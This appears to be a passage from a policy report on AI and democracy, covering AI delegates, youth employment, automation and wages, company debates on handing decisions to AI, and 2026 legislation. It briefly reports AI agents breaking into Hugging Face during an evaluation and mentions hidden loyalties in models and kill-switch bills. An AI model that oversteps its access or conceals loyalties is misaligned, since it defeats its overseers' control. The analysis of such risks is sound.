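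It is less clear how much the agreement would be worth. A group might endorse a statement that the city should "cut traffic without hurting poorer drivers" and still be split over the charge. A council could avoid this by asking the group to choose between specific options. The system also doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The residents never talk directly to each other. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, see a tension between letting far more people deliberate and keeping the deliberation authentic.

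AI can also help when people talk to each other. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model suggested more polite wording to Americans who disagreed about gun control. They accepted its suggestions about two-thirds of the time, and then rated the conversations more highly and showed more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. In another experiment, in Afghanistan, adding AI to discussions between men and women widened the range of ideas the women contributed.

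Simply correcting people's mistakes about their opponents might also reduce hostility. Summerfield and colleagues cite research in which Republicans thought 32% of Democrats were gay, bisexual or transgender, when the figure was 6%. Democrats thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when only 2% did. A chatbot could easily correct both mistakes if people asked.

### Should every citizen have an AI delegate?

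Some researchers would go further and give each citizen an AI delegate that votes on her behalf, like the digital twins that Bullock and colleagues consider. This would address a real weakness of elections, in which one vote has to cover hundreds of issues. A voter who likes one party's tax policy and another's housing policy must give up one of them. A delegate could vote on each issue separately, including the many she has no time to read about.

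*Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* tested the idea with data from an experiment in which people chose between policy proposals during Brazil's 2022 election. The models predicted people's choices better than a rule that they would support everything their preferred candidate proposed. That rule is easy to beat, but ordinary elections rest on roughly the same assumption. Summerfield and colleagues also mention a successful pilot in which AI agents voted on food distribution on behalf of the people affected. That task was narrow, and predicting what someone would think about a new inheritance law is much harder.

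As with digital twins, the danger is that many delegates make the same mistake. Suppose 48% of citizens support a bill, one company supplies 40% of all delegates, and a fault makes 5% of that company's delegates vote for the bill when their owners oppose it. The bill then gets 50% of the vote. The company could decide any vote that close, deliberately or not, and might do so dozens of times a year if it supplied delegates for every vote.

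The voting method can limit the damage. *Generative AI voting* simulated AI representatives with data from American presidential elections and from a vote on city projects, and found that fairer ways of combining votes made the outcome less sensitive to AI's biases. One such method, equal shares, gives every voter control of an equal part of a budget. If a city has €1 million to spend on projects and 100,000 residents, each controls €10, and a project wins when its supporters can pay for it together. A fault in 3,000 delegates would affect only €30,000 of spending, whereas under majority rule it could change which side controls the whole budget. But this works only for decisions that can be divided, which excludes yes-or-no questions such as whether to introduce a driving charge.

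Delegates would also weaken the secret ballot. A paper ballot stops employers and spouses from checking how someone voted, which makes it hard to buy or force votes. A delegate needs a record of its owner's opinions, and a company or government with access to those records would know how millions of people vote. If delegates read the news before voting, swarms could aim false stories at them instead of at their owners.

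Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard and a co-author of the 2024 review, has asked whether a device in his pocket might one day vote for him thousands of times a day. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), he and Nathan Sanders argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, whether for good or harm. They want governments to support public AI models as an alternative to private companies' models. A public model such as Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers publish its training data and methods, would be easier to inspect. But if everyone's AI delegate ran on it, its faults would affect every vote, and the government would control the supplier. Several competing suppliers, some of them public, would be safer.

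Even an accurate delegate might leave its owner less free. Political freedom, the subject of Matthew Botvinick's *AI and Political Freedom* (2026), has more than one meaning. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else could interfere in their choices at will, even if they never do. By that standard, a citizen whose delegate always voted as she wished would still be unfree if the supplier could secretly change its votes.

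Before giving delegates any power, a city could ask 1,000 residents to vote on the driving charge themselves and compare each answer with the delegate's. A fault that turned 2% of votes from no to yes would change about 20 of them, enough to notice if other mistakes were rare and went equally in both directions. An ordinary opinion poll of the same size has a margin of error of about three points and could easily miss a shift that small. The city would have to repeat the test after every update to the model, and it would need residents who still followed local politics closely enough to have their own views.

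## What would people still do, and should they keep the final say?

If AI and robots could do every task more cheaply than people, few people could live on their wages, and most would depend on what they owned or what the state paid them. This hasn't happened yet. By 2026 American firms were employing fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about whether AI was the cause, and unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped. The heads of the leading AI companies say people should keep governing. The best argument for this is that knowing the right answer doesn't give anyone the right to rule, so it holds even if AI makes better decisions. But having the final say does little good unless enough people can still judge what AI proposes.

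### Are young workers already losing out?

The most striking evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

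Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates bring to a job.

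Remote work is the main rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries up to 2025. Most jobs that can be done from home are also jobs that AI can help with, so the two effects are easy to confuse. When each is analysed separately, a large increase in exposure (two standard deviations) predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank and was often indistinguishable from zero. This is plausible because beginners are harder to supervise and teach when they work from home.

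The timing also counts against AI as the cause of weak junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) likewise finds that graduates were already taking longer to get jobs with high exposure to language models. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* attributes the weak job market to the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. EPI's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs.

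Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains when they allow for remote work and interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. But they accept that it shrinks when they allow for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

South Korea is a useful comparison because people there work from home much less than Americans do. Employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and the Bank of Korea found that 94% of the losses were in industries highly exposed to AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. South Korea's shrinking population of young people would reduce youth employment anyway, but it doesn't explain why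 nearly all the losses were in exposed industries.

If AI were shutting recent graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should have risen in summer 2026, when many were looking for a first job. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump from earlier summers in American survey data for June to August. The rate also didn't rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were the same when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

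This can be true even if the payroll study is right. A graduate who hoped to be a data analyst but works in a café is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. According to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, which mostly means they had jobs that don't need a degree. That share has been near 40% for decades, so it is weak evidence of a change.

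AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but by less than the 19% gap suggests. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, before AI agents could handle tasks lasting several hours, so they don't cover the effect of those agents on jobs now. The effect could matter to governments well before it shows up in total employment. Lambert and Schindler describe early jobs as the main way people build skill. If a tax office hired no trainees from 2027, it would have few people in 2045 who had ever done an audit, and therefore few who could tell whether AI had done one properly.

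### What happens to wages if AI can do everything?

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models wages under full automation. In the model, work consists of many small tasks. People can do any of them, but machines can do only those that have been automated, starting with the simplest. Wages depend on how fast automation spreads to new tasks compared with how fast new machines are built.

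In an invented example with the same logic, each unit of output needs ten tasks in equal amounts. There are 100 workers, and one machine does as much as one worker.

| Tasks that machines can do | Number of machines | Total output | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 300 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 9 of 10 | 300 | 40 | 0.1 |
| 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| All 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the number of people limits output because only people can do the other five tasks. Two-thirds of the machines stand idle, so employers compete for people, not machines. When machines can do nine tasks, only 40 people are needed for the tenth. The other 60 compete with machines and can earn no more than a machine does, which holds down everyone's wage. Compared with the first row, output has doubled and wages have halved, even though a tenth of the work still needs people. If firms then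 build enough machines, people become scarce again and wages rise tenfold. Once machines can also do the last task, wages fall back to what a machine earns, while output rises slightly.

Wages could therefore rise for years and then collapse, so high wages in 2030 wouldn't rule out a later fall. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can keep rising forever if there are always more complex tasks that machines can't yet do. Wages fall for good only if there is a limit to how complex human work can get and machines reach it. AI that matched people only at intellectual work would not reach that limit.

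The example exaggerates the swings, because it doesn't let firms use more of one task to save on another. A machine's wage might also buy a lot, since machines would make most goods cheap. But land would stay scarce, so someone on that wage might afford plenty of clothes and still be unable to pay rent. Korinek and Suh warn that scarce resources could also make the fall in wages worse. Some people would earn more because customers want a person to do the work. Chess players still draw audiences decades after computers overtook them, but only the best can live on the prize money.

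### Income and control without wages

If wages collapsed, people would need another source of income. They would also lose the leverage that comes from being able to stop work, so it matters how much control each new source of income gives them.

| Scheme | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments from taxes | The same for everyone, at a level the legislature sets | Only through elections |
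| A public fund that owns shares in AI companies | Rises and falls with profits | Through the government, which votes the shares |
| Shares that each person owns | Rises and falls with profits | A small vote each, unless the shares carry none or people sell them |
| Jobs that the law reserves for people | A wage for those who get one | Large for a judge, very small for a petrol attendant |

Cash payments are the quickest to start. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion, around a tenth of the country's current output. Full automation could make that easily affordable, but a legislature could cut the payments in any budget.

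A public fund could pay the same dividend without new taxes once it was large enough. At a return of 4%, paying each person $12,000 a year would take $300,000 per person, roughly what Norway's fund holds for each Norwegian. A government that waited until AI companies had become very valuable would have to pay a very high price for that much stock, or seize it. Politicians could also cut the dividend. Alaska has paid residents one from its oil fund every year since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it and each resident received $1,022.

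A government can't cut a dividend so easily if people own the shares themselves, but people may sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed the money, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Shares that nobody could sell would avoid this, but each owner would still have very little influence over the company, especially if its founders held shares with extra votes.

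Reserving jobs for people can protect either their income or their control. New Jersey bans drivers from filling their own tanks, which keeps petrol attendants in work but gives them no power over anyone. A law requiring a human judge, juror or tax inspector would employ far fewer people, but people would still make some decisions. A sensible policy would provide income through payments or shares and reserve jobs mainly where they carry authority. Reserving those jobs only makes sense if people should keep the authority even when AI would use it better.

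### What the AI companies said in November 2026

AI companies began to argue about this openly in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees that people will, and often should, transfer authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. They compared this to self-driving cars, saying that people should mostly stop driving once the cars are clearly safer. An old product slide revealed in a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

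Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied the same day that he wanted any such thing. NDTV Profit published his post in full. He wrote that people have defended autocracy for thousands of years as faster and more decisive. Even if they were right, he argued, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-government for efficiency, and he said the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

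He distinguishes governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating such tasks will save many lives, but he would limit AI's role in building its own successors and might slow or stop some uses that threaten jobs. He also accepts that people may want to keep doing some things themselves even if AI does them better.

Both accounts could be accurate, because Mills described what some employees believe and Amodei described what he advocates. But Mills also cites his own earlier remarks. In February 2026 he said of safety-critical and life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That could mean controlling a car's brakes, which is clearly a task. It could also mean deciding which of two patients gets a donated liver, and software that does this also applies a rule about whose life comes first. Similarly,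 a benefits agency's AI applies a rule about who qualifies when it decides what "unable to work" means. Amodei acknowledges many hard cases like these, and he wants society, governments, companies and individuals each to settle some of them.

His rivals said much the same about handing over control. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it a "terrible idea" at a conference that month (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with" handing society over to AI. Common Dreams quotes a reply from Will Fithian, the statistician who reanalysed METR's time horizons. He broadly agreed with Wang's post but pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down, or that governments should make it do so.

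Amodei complained that some rivals repeat slogans about human control while selling the same products. He has a point, since every leading company is trying to build agents that need less supervision. Agreement among chief executives is therefore weak evidence that people will stay in charge. Agencies and firms could hand over control through thousands of purchases that no buyer would describe as giving up power.

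### Did the public choose this?

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Garrison Lovely (2026), a journalist who is critical of the AI industry, argues that Amodei's defence avoids the first question a legitimate democratic process would ask, which is whether to build AI that replaces human labour at all. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," he writes. He notes that Amodei has suggested representative governments could one day help to write Claude's constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are slow. Amodei has also said that joint oversight by democratic governments would take years, although he thinks very powerful AI could arrive in 2027. On that timetable, the public would get its say after the most important choice, whether to build such AI, had already been made.

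In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) made a similar argument two years earlier. They ask whether democracies should permit the pursuit of AGI, and say it is plainly undemocratic for private companies to decide this alone. They distinguish democratic input from democratic control, because whoever invites input also decides which questions are open. Anthropic, for example, once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution but didn't ask them whether to build Claude. If the public did want AGI, Lazar and Pascal would add a large public research programme, since companies will otherwise set their priorities to suit investors.

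One objection is that democracies normally allow whatever they haven't banned. Nobody held a referendum on the car or the internet, and voters elect legislatures that could stop AI companies. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. But people could regulate cars after seeing what they did. If AI might take away the public's ability to change course, allowing it by default is much riskier. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to stop.

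Most recent polls don't test Lovely's claim about how people would vote. Castro reports a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, but people can object to the noise and the electricity bills without objecting to AGI. The Future of Life Institute asked a more relevant question in October 2025. Of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its 64% combines people who would wait with people who would never allow it. The poll supports Lovely's view that Americans wouldn't approve the project as companies now pursue it, but it doesn't show that they would reject it under all conditions.

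He also doubts that any other country's public would agree, but this claim is less certain. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Online surveys in China reach mainly educated city dwellers, and people who like today's products may not want a machine that can do every job. But a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that every public would vote the same way.

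### If AI decides better, why not let it?

The argument for giving AI the final say is that some political decisions are better than others, AI will come to know which ones better than people do, and whoever knows best should decide. The philosopher David Estlund answered this kind of argument about human experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He is willing to accept the first two claims but rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know exactly what you should eat, for example, but that doesn't entitle her to control what you eat.

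Estlund's reason is that governments enforce their decisions, so the case for obeying them must be one every reasonable person could accept. Reasonable people can always suspect that a proposed group of experts has biases nobody has found yet. That suspicion applies strongly to AI, because a few companies train it and auditors can miss a loyalty someone has hidden in a model.

A supporter of handover could reply that twenty years of excellent results would leave no reasonable grounds for suspicion. That may be right for some decisions, such as when to issue a flood warning, because everyone can check whether a flood came. If an AI system had always given better warnings than the weather service, few people would insist on a human forecaster. But there is no agreed test for a tax rate. People disagree about how much growth is worth how much inequality, so they could disagree about whether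 the same record was good.

Estlund argues that fairness alone can't justify democracy, because tossing a coin is also fair. In his view, democracy must also be acceptable to all reasonable people and better than chance at reaching good decisions. It doesn't have to be better than every alternative, so on his account AI could make better decisions than voters without gaining the right to replace them.

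People who value democracy only for its results can't give that answer. If they became sure that AI rule would keep people safer, richer and freer, they would have to support it, though they could still ask how anyone would remove the AI if it went wrong. Others value democracy because it gives people equal standing, so that no citizen is another's superior. Under AI rule, someone would have to choose the system, train it and approve its updates, and that person would be everyone else's superior. If nobody kept such control, a supporter of AI rule might say that people would be perfectly equal because none of them would have any power, but they would be equal only as subjects. Lazar and Pascal's principle also requires citizens to govern together, which they could not do if they made no decisions.

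A legislature can delegate decisions and still keep the final say. Many legislatures let an independent central bank set interest rates because its experts do it better. But the legislature defines the bank's job, can read its reasons and can change the law. An AI system could have authority on the same terms, as long as people could use those powers in practice.

### What is a veto worth if no one can assess the advice?

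In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher extended Estlund's concern about rule by experts to algocracy, by which he means government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can decide. He argued that decision-making that people can't follow or take part in could lose its legitimacy even if the results were good. He considered both resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, for example by improving people's own abilities, and doubted that either would fully work.

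Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. An official who can't tell which ones, but wants to seem careful, rejects 50 at random. On average she blocks one mistake and 49 good recommendations, so the agency would do better without her veto. If she could spot 12 of the 20 mistakes and wrongly rejected only ten good recommendations, her veto would be worth having, at least if a mistake does more harm than a delay. The value of a veto therefore depends on how well the official can tell bad recommendations from good ones, and as AI improves, the remaining mistakes become rarer and probably harder to find.

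Other programs could help people check AI, as they did with the Riemann Hypothesis proof. But those programs tested the proof against rules that mathematicians already agreed on. Someone would have to settle disputed questions about fairness before a program could mark anything in a government's budget right or wrong.

People can also judge a system by its results without understanding its reasoning. Few voters understand monetary policy, yet they can remove a government after prices double. They could treat AI the same way if they had figures the AI hadn't produced and someone else could take over the work. An agency that had stopped training people would fail the second condition. This method also works badly for damage that appears slowly. If an AI system underfunded pensions, voters might not find out for 30 years.

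A veto is most useful when people are deciding what they want. A town may keep a bus route that AI has correctly shown to be wasteful, because residents like having it and no expert can overrule them about that. This suggests that people could set the aims and let AI choose the means, but the two are hard to separate. If a minister told an AI system to shorten hospital waiting times and it proposed closing small rural hospitals, she would have to decide how much rural patients' journeys matter, which her instruction hadn't covered. Lazar and Pascal think the temptation to let AI settle such questions will grow as problems arise faster than people can deal with them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. If so, people might keep all their formal powers without knowing how to use them.

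### Should AI systems have votes of their own?

A few writers would make AI systems members of the political community. *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence* (Salmi, 2022) imagines AGIs that vote, stand for office and obey the law like other citizens. Salmi proposes this mainly to protect people. AGIs with a stake in democracy might have less reason to overthrow it, and democratic institutions would still give people a voice if they became a minority. He also suggests that AGIs might disagree with each other and ally with different groups of people instead of uniting against them.

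He assumes that these AGIs have stable values, goals of their own and something like a conscience. Nobody knows how to build that reliably. Even if someone did, giving each AGI one vote would fail because software can be copied. In a country with 30 million voters, a company that started 31 million copies of its model would control a majority by the next day.

A legislature could avoid this by giving AI systems a fixed number of seats in total, but it would still have to decide who would choose the AI members and whether their makers could retrain them. It would also need a reason to include them. If AI systems can suffer or have interests of their own, excluding them entirely might be unjust. If they can't, their votes would only give extra influence to whoever trained them.

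In Britain's 2024 election, a businessman stood for Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve" and received 179 votes. He promised to follow policies that an AI system had worked out with local people. He would have taken the seat himself, while the AI represented voters, much like the AI delegates that some researchers propose.

A legislature could also hear AI systems without giving them votes. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to speak on its behalf. An AI system could have similar human guardians, but it could also argue for itself, perhaps more persuasively than they could.

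## Can democracies adapt in the time the forecasts allow?

Democracies could probably pass the most important protections by the end of 2030, but not by the end of 2027. The laws already on their way deal mainly with accidents and misuse, and hardly address who controls AI. Attempts to gain time have so far produced only voluntary promises, partly because the American government believes that slowing down would help China. Legislatures have acted within days in past emergencies, but some of the powers they granted lasted for decades. Governments can start before they know when human-level AI will arrive, because several useful measures are cheap and would help on any timeline.

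### Which laws would be in force?

The table compares the legal calendar with three possible dates for parity. Forecasters with the shortest timelines expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while surveys with longer timelines put parity in the 2040s or later. The last two rows assume that a new law is proposed in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act took six years and eight months from the first proposal until its main duties took effect, and New York's RAISE Act took 22 months.

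| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | In force for a year | In force for four years | In force, unless repealed |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as benefits, policing and courts (December 2027) | In force for a month | In force for three years | In force, unless repealed |
| Illinois's audits of AI developers (from 2028) | Not yet | In force | In force, unless repealed |
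| EU duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (August 2028) | Not yet | In force for two years | In force, unless repealed |
| American presidential elections held from now on | None | One | At least four |
| A new law as quick as New York's | Not yet | In force since late 2028 | In force |
| A new law as slow as the EU's | Not yet | Not until 2033 | In force |

New York's law makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like California's, it is mainly about disasters, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A company could comply with it and still supply a president with AI that obeyed only him.

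The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the question of power. Its high-risk list includes AI that decides who gets public benefits, helps judges, or is meant to influence how people vote. Developers must test these systems and keep records, and a person must be able to overrule them. But the Act exempts military and national-security uses, where AI that blindly obeys orders would be most dangerous. Its preamble also excludes tax authorities' administrative work from the law-enforcement category, so someone whose disability claim is refused by AI may have more protection than a business owner whose accounts are audited by it. The original text gave public bodies until August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply.

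The American state laws could still be weakened. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The order can't override those laws by itself, as Kennedys' *A short primer to President Trump's Executive Order* points out, so they stand unless a court or Congress removes them.

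Elections give voters few early chances to change course. France elects a president in April 2027 and the United States in November 2028, while Germany, India and Britain are due to hold national elections by the end of 2029. Trump can veto legislation until January 2029. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 75-fold by then.

### Promises to slow down

Two appeals in 2026 sought more time: a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Amodei wants AI's abilities to grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, according to Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi*. He proposes three steps:

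1. Independent evaluators work inside AI companies, check that they keep their safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. The companies agree on common safety standards.
3. Governments cooperate internationally.

He doesn't ask anyone to stop training models. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. The second is harder, because rivals who agreed to limit their progress might break competition law unless a government approved. They would also need a way to measure the pace. The newsletter thezvi reports that in November OpenAI published figures on how well its successive models predict text, and suggested that the industry use such figures to pace itself. These figures would capture progress in initial training but could miss gains from reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent growth in time horizons.

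The White House accord of 29 September is broader but no more binding. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. If a company dismissed its auditor, regulators might accuse the company of misleading the public, but nobody could use the accord to make it hire another.

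The statistician Will Fithian has called for companies to immediately stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiates an international halt with China, according to Common Dreams.

### The case for going fast

Trump's main objection is that a slowdown would give China an advantage. In September he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference and put him on speaker. Trump said that robots would not take over the world and that data centres would bring prosperity to local areas. Soha's *Jensen Huang bác bỏ thuyết tận thế* reports that Trump also said whoever wins the AI race will win everything.

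"We should go as fast as we can irrespective of anybody else," Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, though he added that companies should never release unsafe products. According to Soha, Huang distinguishes real faults, which engineers can trace and fix, from predictions of extinction, which he thinks have no scientific basis. He points to alarming forecasts that failed, such as the prediction that AI would soon replace radiologists. He would address faults through isolated test environments and independent checks, much like financial audits. He sees recursive self-improvement as a combination of familiar training methods, and says it happens inside the laboratory, well before the checks that precede a product's release.

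Huang accepts some pauses. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, notes that he told laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control, weeks before he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. These views are compatible, since a laboratory can have good reasons to pause over dangers far less severe than extinction.

He is right that faults are easier to act on than probabilities of doom. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so checks before release would have come too late to prevent this. Forecasts have also been wrong in the other direction, as the mathematics results showed. Nvidia also has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, since it would sell fewer chips.

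The argument about China is stronger. Epoch AI put the American lead at about seven months. If American companies worked at half speed while China continued at full speed, China would catch up in 14 months, and by then American AI would be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. If American companies stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months, with the same delay. If only the United States slows down, it gains no more time than its lead, unless Chinese developers depend on copying American models and slow down too. Seven months is about a third of the time New York needed for its law.

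The administration has partly undercut this argument. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators on 3 December that "America must win the global AI competition". Senators from both parties accused him of endangering national security over chips smuggled to China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

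### What the United States and China have agreed

Only a joint slowdown by the United States and China would gain much more than seven months, and the two governments have begun to talk. They held their first AI dialogue in September, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, and Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a safety channel. In the next round, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries plan to share testing methods and create a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents.

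Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". It also quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua, whose more general account refers to keeping AI under human control.

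If both sides kept the military promise, their armies would still contain people who could refuse an unlawful order. But neither government has announced a way to check compliance, and the promise as Bessent described it doesn't cover police or domestic surveillance.

These agreements do not limit how fast either country develops AI. On the day of the summit, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think new American limits on chip exports and the changed politics in Washington could strain relations again.

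The Cold War offers some encouragement. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. But they didn't agree to limit how many missiles they had until 1972. The test ban was easier partly because each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from far away. Training an AI model is much harder to detect, so a joint slowdown would probably need inspections of data centres or devices that report what chips are doing.

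### What has happened since the midterms

The elections of November 2026 showed that voters can push AI up the agenda quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll question doesn't separate worries about superintelligence from worries about electricity bills.

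Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. By Lau and colleagues' count, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Democrats will therefore need some Republican votes to pass most laws, and many more if Trump vetoes them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections.

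Members of Congress have put forward several ways to regain control:

- The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to cover recursive self-improvement.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies able to shut down their systems, and let the government order them to do so after certain disasters.
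- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed.

The third bill shows how hard it is to write a threshold into law. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without permission. Existing models seem to have both, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on its other criteria.

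None of these bills had become law by early December. House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate serious AI failures quickly and advise Congress. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will ask how the military uses AI in planning and what limits apply. Those questions could matter more for the balance of power than most of the bills.

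The administration has acted mainly against China. In November it moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and blacklisted seven companies in South-East Asia. Its approach at home remains voluntary. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that the election leaves the administration's existing orders in place, and that Congress can investigate them or withhold funding but would struggle to replace them without the president's signature.

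### Is 2025–2030 the decisive window?

In *Before AGI arrives*, a policy brief for the European University Institute, Vladimír Šucha (2025) argues that democracies have until about 2030 to bring AI under effective control. He says that AI is improving exponentially while governments make policy at their usual speed, and that private companies already control 85–90% of the computing power and talent. He proposes new forms of governance, international coordination and €5 billion a year of public investment. He fears a permanent loss of democratic power if governments fail.

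The EU's timetable shows that the mismatch in speed is real. But Weyl, Evans and White, in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, recall that American industrial firms and political machines had gathered enormous power before reformers won antitrust enforcement, independent regulators and a professional civil service. This suggests that democracies may still be able to act after missing an early chance.

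Full automation could remove that second chance, because reformers relied on strikes, votes and officials who were willing to enforce new laws. Democracies can therefore still reform until governments and companies no longer need people who could refuse to cooperate, which might be years after AI reaches human level. If a ministry takes five years to adopt AI, the legislature has five more years to set the terms. But the time for reform could be shorter if a president or company gained exclusive control of far better AI. Šucha's deadline is sensible for preventing that kind of concentration, but too early as a general limit on reform.

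His €5 billion looks small given the dangers he fears, at less than 1% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. It could pay for a lot of inspectors and research, but it is too little to give Europe much control over the leading models.

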